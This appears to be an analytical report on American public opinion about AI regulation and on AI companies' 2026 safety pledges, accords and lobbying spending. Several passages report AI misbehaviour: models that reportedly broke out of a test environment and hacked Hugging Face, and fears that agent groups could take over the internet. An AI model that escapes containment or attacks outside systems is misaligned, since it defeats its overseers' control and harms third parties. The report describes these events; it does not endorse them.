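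Support for stopping AI development also depends on the alternative pollsters offer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Asked to choose between a temporary ban and no rules at all, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no rules. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose standards. An advocate of a pause could quote the first result and an AI company the second, but both are consistent with a public that mainly wants enforceable standards.

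The wording of a poll question affects which AI rules people choose, and who they think should make them, more than whether they want any rules. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, even after reading a counterargument. Opponents of strict rules often warn that these would help China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when 2,702 registered voters were asked about that trade-off in April, a majority still preferred stricter regulation.

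### Speaking about the rules and writing them

People can accept that a company has a right to comment on a bill without wanting it to draft the bill. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people want companies to draft bills. The polling company asked 1,690 adults in June about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15 percent thought both motives were equal. A third did not know enough to say.

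If the government and an AI company disagreed about safety, 49 percent of respondents wanted the government to have the final say and 16 percent wanted the company to have it. Support for outside checks was higher, with 89 percent favouring each of two measures, making companies publish safety-test results and having independent reviews before release. Those two figures are probably somewhat inflated, because respondents had to support or oppose each measure and could not say they were unsure.

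The public has no clear favourite to oversee AI. Just Capital, which rates large companies, surveyed 1,000 adults online on August 18, 2026, and reported the results in *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. The most popular choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, at 23 percent, followed by a coalition of AI industry leaders at 18 percent and an international board of industry experts at 13 percent. One in five weren't sure. Just Capital's summary attributes the first three figures to daily AI users, but they appear to be for all adults, because the summary elsewhere gives the industry coalition 18 percent overall and 29 percent among daily users.

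People who use AI every day were thus more willing to let the industry oversee itself, but 78 percent of them still supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72 percent of all adults. The survey did not use a random sample, so small differences like this one may not hold in the wider population.

In other surveys, people also ranked companies below independent bodies. Navigator Research found that the group people trusted most to regulate AI was experts outside both government and the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how such systems develop. AI companies came fourth, after international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

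Overall, the surveys show more support for companies speaking than for companies deciding. But most of the questions about speaking concern businesses in general, and different people answered the two sets of questions. None of these pollsters asked the same respondents whether an AI company should testify on a bill, propose amendments to it and write its first draft, which could show how much involvement people accept.

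### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. In the remaining vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

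Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, but others impose requirements on developers. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for developments above certain limits on land, electricity or water use. Perry, also in Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Voters had favoured limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year, and three more were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

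A vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote for AI regulation, since even people who use ChatGPT every day and oppose all AI safety laws may not want a data centre nearby. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure.

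The places that voted weren't typical either, because a town is more likely to hold a vote if a company wants to build a data centre there or residents have organised against one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of voters nationally supported limiting data-centre construction, including 43 percent of Republicans. That majority is much narrower than 40 results out of 41 might suggest. The ballots are stronger evidence than a poll in one respect, though, because most of them had consequences for the people voting.

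### How opinion could reach company decisions

Public opinion can affect a company's position on AI policy only if someone the company depends on acts on that opinion. Customers could leave, employees could protest or resign, investors could demand changes, and lawmakers could pass stricter rules.

So far, customers have used AI more despite distrusting it. Pew found that 49 percent of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, although it changed the question slightly between the two surveys. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in a year. In Just Capital's survey, 72 percent of daily users said that a slowdown in development would increase their trust in AI models, but they would not necessarily abandon a company that refused to slow down. Conway and colleagues found only a correlation between customers' politics and companies' stances, and figures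 for total use don't show whether some customers switched AI companies over politics. A better test would follow the customers of two similar companies after only one of them took a position on a bill.

Employees have a clearer precedent for influencing what a company does with AI. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. However, the protest was about a contract rather than a law, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025. Skilled AI researchers have more influence than most staff because they are hard to replace, but they may not want the company to speak for them. In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 60 percent of employed Americans said their employer should not communicate a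 stance on current events to its staff. More than half did want to hear about a few subjects, mainly those affecting their working lives, such as healthcare.

Investors can put proposals to a vote. In 2024, more than a third of the votes cast at Apple's annual meeting backed a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines for AI. The proposal failed, and it did not ask Apple to support any particular law. Investors also often lack the information to judge a company's conduct. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest American companies and found that 498 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI-related subjects. Only 10 percent disclosed a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation.

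Fear of legislation may be the strongest pressure on companies, since a law binds them whether or not their customers and staff care. A company that expects strict rules might offer a voluntary commitment to make them seem unnecessary, or support a mild bill to prevent a tougher one. In early October 2026, about a month before the midterm elections, President Trump said several leading AI developers had agreed to follow safety principles that included independent audits. According to 商傳媒, the agreements set out no consequences for breaking them. The timing is consistent with companies responding to public concern but doesn't prove it, because warnings about rogue AI systems were also in the news and the White House had its own reasons to want an agreement.

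Lawmakers also have to believe that voters will punish them. In a Demand Progress poll, 46 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to vote for their member of Congress if that member supported a bill blocking all state AI laws, while 30 percent said they would be more likely to. But people often overestimate how much a single issue will affect their vote. By early October, Congress had not passed an AI regulation bill, even though large majorities of the public favoured one. A company facing hostile voters can also keep its policy and change its tactics, for example by funding election advertisements about issues other than AI.

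## What technology leaders have said and pledged

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 to license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring prior government approval would be disastrous. In September 2026 he agreed with a close rival that AI companies needed to slow down. Over the same years the companies signed several voluntary commitments, which may have made a law less likely or given lawmakers a starting point for one.

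### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. His proposal would exempt small companies and less capable open models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to build on existing regulators and to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

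A licensing requirement could have stopped a reckless release, but it could also have protected OpenAI, which could afford to comply, from later competitors that could not. Altman's testimony is consistent with both motives, and it had little downside for OpenAI because no licensing bill was close to passing.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. By then, President Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI oversight, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. When Senator Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe and required prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still supported some regulation, as long as it did not slow American companies down.

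The two positions are partly compatible, since Altman's 2023 licence would have covered only the most capable models and Cruz was asking about a broader system. But requiring a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, so Altman had changed his mind about his main request. Other executives moved less. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard, a much lighter rule than a licence.

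OpenAI returned to the subject a year later with a proposal for federal rules. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the company published it on June 2, 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei also asked for faster government action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

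### What Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for in September 2026

Calls to slow AI development grew over the summer. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Anthropic called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development, and Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

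Four days later, on September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that groups of AI agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

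He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since competitors who agree to restrict what they make can break antitrust law.
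3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

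The other leaders responded the same day and asked for far less. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, linked to the essay and wrote "Dario is right", but did not say which parts he would carry out or whether he wanted a law. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. His post contained no request to government; *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces it in full. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

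News reports sometimes treated these statements as the same position. The Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described all three men as seeking more government oversight. That is accurate for Amodei, but on September 12 Altman promised some self-regulation and Musk agreed.

Sceptics quickly asked who would benefit. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend policy in its favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, so Anthropic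 has a commercial reason to want one. That has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### How the White House responded

Trump rejected the idea at first. On September 13 he told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. He said "we could put guardrails" but added that the country had to stay ahead of China. The next day, the Associated Press reported, he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

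Congress was more divided. Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Senate Republican leader John Thune said he had spoken to Democrat Amy Klobuchar on the night of September 12 about legislation the two were working on. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to propose that developers be able to shut down their systems.

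On September 29 Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch and announced an agreement with them, which he called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who might sit on it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within 17 days, the White House had gone from dismissing the companies' concerns to sponsoring their promises, but it still opposed new legal duties.

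### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The accord followed several earlier pledges. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, report what their models could and could not do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

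Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani's *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Those zeros may partly reflect secrecy, since a company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that did nothing, which is a serious weakness in a pledge meant to reassure them.

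Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 at an international summit organised by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep them below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies were to publish their plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

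### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by how dangerous they could be and required stronger protections at each level. The company promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models' abilities, and to resume only when they caught up. This was among the most demanding commitments any developer had made, because it could have forced Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued.

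In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Kaplan's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. If the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the careful one will lose its influence over the industry's behavior. But anyone could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition grew, which shows that such a promise may last only until it puts the company at a disadvantage.

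The decision also helps explain why Amodei's September plan had Anthropic admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but limit its rate of progress only if they did too. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That leaves Anthropic to judge when to stop, whereas the 2023 policy described in advance what would trigger a pause.

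### The Super Intelligence accord

On September 29, Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). He signed the accord along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

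Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
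2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers about their own promises, but it would struggle to prove in court that a company's controls were not "robust".

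The accord is weaker than Amodei's plan in several ways. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Amodei wanted evaluators with employee-like access who would report incidents, while an auditor under the accord could visit once a year and see what the company chose to show. The auditor's findings go to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish them. A board committee may have more authority than an internal safety team, but its members also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late.

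Among the signatories, Zuckerberg called the pledge "a start", as The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports, and so did Amodei. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei's remark with that of Sacks, who said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Congress has most of its work still ahead if Amodei is right, and less if Sacks is.

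### How a pledge can prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), an economics paper about pollution, offers a theory of why an industry regulates itself when nobody has forced it to. Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money organising, informing themselves and lobbying. If companies voluntarily do enough, the law would add too little benefit to justify that effort.

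Suppose a strict AI safety law would be worth 100 to the public and cost companies 60. Citizens could guarantee its passage by spending 30 on a campaign. If the companies do nothing, citizens will campaign because they gain 70 (100 minus 30).

Now suppose the companies act first and adopt measures that are worth 71 to the public and cost the companies 35. A law would add only 29, which is less than the 30 it would cost to pass, so citizens drop the campaign. The companies save 25 and the public gets 71 instead of 70, so both sides are better off, although the public never gets the full protection of the law.

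The size of the voluntary effort depends on the threat. If an alarming accident lowers the cost of organising a campaign to 10, the measures have to be worth more than 90 to prevent the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more in American states where conservation groups had more members, though those states may have differed in other ways.

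The good result depends on citizens knowing what the companies' measures are worth. Suppose measures that look worth 71 are really worth 20. Citizens still drop the campaign, and end up 50 worse off than if they had fought for the law. People can measure pollution from outside a factory, but they can't see how a developer tests its models. The theory also assumes that companies act before citizens decide whether to campaign. A written promise is easier to reverse than a new filter on a chimney, and a company can abandon it once the public has lost interest. Outside evaluators would help citizens judge what the measures are worth, but wouldn't stop companies from abandoning their promises.

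The timing of the September statements fits the theory. Berkowitz observed that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were urging Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. He suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the following week found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

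But a law might have failed anyway. The Associated Press notes that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, with little result, and that a bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled. The president's opposition to new rules was another obstacle. The accord gave him an answer when voters asked what he was doing about AI, so it may have helped him at least as much as it helped the companies.

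### How a pledge can become a law

Voluntary commitments can also make legislation easier. They give lawmakers tested wording and evidence that companies can comply without going out of business. A company that already pays for safety measures has a reason to support a law that makes its competitors pay for them. The accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

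California has set a precedent for writing voluntary pledges into law. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those that companies had promised at Seoul. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House's voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks of a safety framework. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees the voluntary framework in Trump's June order as a continuation of Biden's 2023 approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security. An approach that survives a change of president is more likely to become law, but this one is still voluntary.

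Amodei's November essay deliberately uses pledges in this way. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and broader control over the pace of progress. Anthropic, which had also drafted a federal bill, said it was taking first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

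A law that copies a pledge lets the companies choose the starting point for debate. In the numerical example, the public is guaranteed 71 if Congress writes the companies' measures into law, but lawmakers may never debate the stricter version worth 100. The guarantee is still valuable because no company could then withdraw its promise as Anthropic did in February.

Some voluntary arrangements have government pressure behind them from the beginning. The administration finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In June the administration had applied export controls to two Anthropic models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. After that, a developer would probably not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. Such a review can restrain companies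 more than the accord does, but the public cannot read its terms, and a later administration could change them without a vote.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

None of the pledges had set a level of capability at which a developer had to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

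Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gives the words that actually follow the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

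A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a limit would forbid a lab from going below a certain score until it had proved that its safeguards work. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation to measure, and models tend to become more generally capable as they get better at prediction.

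Kaplan replied on December 4, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

His last objection is that a model can become more capable without its perplexity falling. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as fixing software. This second stage can make the model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep using reinforcement learning to make the agents that worry Amodei more capable.

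Comparing models with people is also difficult. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small models of the time. Those models could not do most office jobs, so this measure is a poor guide to the gap between AI and people in abilities that matter for safety.

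Kaplan's criticism may be right and also serve Anthropic's interests, since a company that dislikes a particular limit can always find faults in the measure. But he released data that competitors could use and did not reject limits in principle. Both companies now publicly support some form of limit, though neither has committed itself to a number. They differ on a technical question that outside researchers can help to answer.

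### What a public position cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company takes a position the government dislikes. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

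Amodei publicly refused to give way in late February 2026. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Besides affecting Anthropic's own contracts, the label may require defence contractors to keep Claude out of their military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

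The government had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

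If the appeals court's reasoning stands, the government could use it against other developers, since any company that updates its models or controls how they behave has some influence over them. A company considering a public refusal would have to assume it might lose more than the contract. The California ruling gives it some protection, but only after months in court.

The dispute resembles Georgia's withdrawal of Delta's tax break, but the stakes are higher and the issue is closer to Anthropic's business. Anthropic was negotiating a sale as well as taking a position on surveillance and weapons, so it is hard to say how much it was punished for the contract terms it sought and how much for its public statements. The California court's finding of retaliation is the best evidence that the statements mattered.

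The penalty did not cripple Anthropic. Karpf noted in September that the company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was ahead of OpenAI. It may also have gained some customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps just after Trump's order, although the heavy news coverage would probably have attracted users whatever they thought of the dispute. A smaller company that depended on government work might not have survived the same penalty.

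Amodei kept speaking publicly during the dispute. He published his call for a slowdown while both designations were still contested, and he signed the accord beside Trump four days after the appeals court ruled against his company.

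## Lobbying by companies and trade associations

While Amodei was publicly refusing the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists were privately discussing military procurement and supply-chain risk with Congress and the White House. In their federal lobbying reports, companies disclose roughly how much they spend and who lobbies for them, but not what they asked for.

### How a lobbying campaign works

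A company usually starts by hiring people who already know lawmakers and their staff. Anthropic (2026) listed seven lobbyists in its report for January to March, three of them new. One of the three had been deputy chief of staff to Derek Tran, a House Democrat, until January. Another had worked for Senator Patty Murray for about twelve years and then served as the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Senior House aides may not lobby their old office for a year after they leave, but they can approach other members immediately.

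Companies also hire outside lobbying firms. The *Lobbying Registration* that Fierce Government Relations filed for Anthropic took effect in November 2025. OpenAI paid the firm Miller Strategies in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Some lobbyists work for several AI companies at once. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI between April and June, including 31 from outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

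The lobbyists then ask for meetings, mostly with aides, to explain how a bill would affect the company and what they would like changed. Some meet the president. On December 10, 2025, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman joined technology executives at a televised meeting with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), they successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the next day, but officials must have started preparing it before the meeting, so the meeting is poor evidence of who influenced the order.

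OpenAI had a clearer role in the executive order of June 2026, which lets developers, including OpenAI, voluntarily submit models for a government cybersecurity review of up to 30 days before release. The Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House.

Lobbyists get more from a meeting if they bring proposed wording. An aide covering several subjects may welcome a paragraph ready to paste into a bill. Changing "shall" to "may" can turn a duty into an option. If a lawmaker accepts the wording, it appears in the official record as the lawmaker's own amendment. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges that Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry complete immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. Outsiders can't easily check this because the negotiations were private.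 Companies that want more regulation also supply wording, as Anthropic did when it drafted a federal AI bill.

Companies use coalition letters to show lawmakers that they have allies. A trade association or lead company drafts the letter, circulates it and softens anything that potential signatories dislike. A letter signed by hospitals, retailers and start-ups looks less self-serving than one from a single AI developer, even if that developer wrote most of it.

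### The Austin trip

Companies also use briefings, product demonstrations and trips to reach aides before they have a particular request to make of them. In late May 2026, a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the ITI Institute paid for the trip. The institute is a nonprofit that belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that lobbies for a federal law to preempt state AI laws.

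The sponsor's guests included an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, and senior lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went. Aides like these are valuable contacts because they read draft bills, advise on amendments and decide which lobbyists get a meeting.

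If an organisation employs lobbyists, House rules generally limit the trips it pays for to about a day, which is one reason for a trade association to have a separate nonprofit. Aides also have to report privately funded travel soon after they return, so the public can learn more about who went on such a trip than about who attended an ordinary meeting in Washington.

On June 4, four days after the aides got back, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would have required large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and barred states from passing new AI regulations for three years. ITI's chief executive praised the draft and said he looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation". The watchdog group Public Citizen criticised it for taking away states' power to protect consumers.

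The trip probably had little effect on the draft, which at 269 pages was too long to have been written in four days. The draft also included mandatory audits, although Shaw says that ITI and its members had been lobbying for voluntary safety standards. The trip could have had more effect on later revisions, because Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft for discussion, and the aides who would help revise it had just spent three days getting to know the people who wanted changes. Consumer groups can make their case to the same aides, but few could afford to fly a dozen of them to another state.

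### What companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

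The largest technology companies spend more, but their budgets are growing more slowly. Meta spent the most of any of them in the third quarter, $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), close to the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Anthropic, by contrast, spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*). The table also uses Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for Amazon. All the figures come from the companies' filings.

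| Company | Federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third | Gold |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | Second | Issue One |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | First | Axios |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | Second | Issue One |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Second | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Second | Issue One |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Second | Issue One |

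Published totals often differ. Google's figure is usually lower than Alphabet's because Alphabet files through more than one subsidiary. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the table add up to $4.4 million for the second quarter, but the Project On Government Oversight's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. The Project may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which would count their fees twice. If it used the same method throughout, its growth rates are more reliable than its dollar amounts.

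Counts of AI lobbying across the whole economy depend even more on the method. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The report counted anyone whose filing mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a bank's lobbyist who raised AI once counted the same as one who worked on it all year. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) puts lobbying firms' AI-related revenue at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. More than 100 of the firms' clients had never hired lobbyists before.

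Large technology companies have also spent more on state lobbying since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills such as the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of large models. By December 2025, the legislature had passed the bill, the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it, and companies were preparing for the next session.

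### One filing, line by line

Anthropic filed its report for the first quarter of 2026 on April 20. Its main entries, with the line numbers on the standard form, were:

- **Line 13, spending.** Anthropic reported $1,560,000. The form asks for a single total, so nobody can tell how much of it went on export controls and how much on safety rules.
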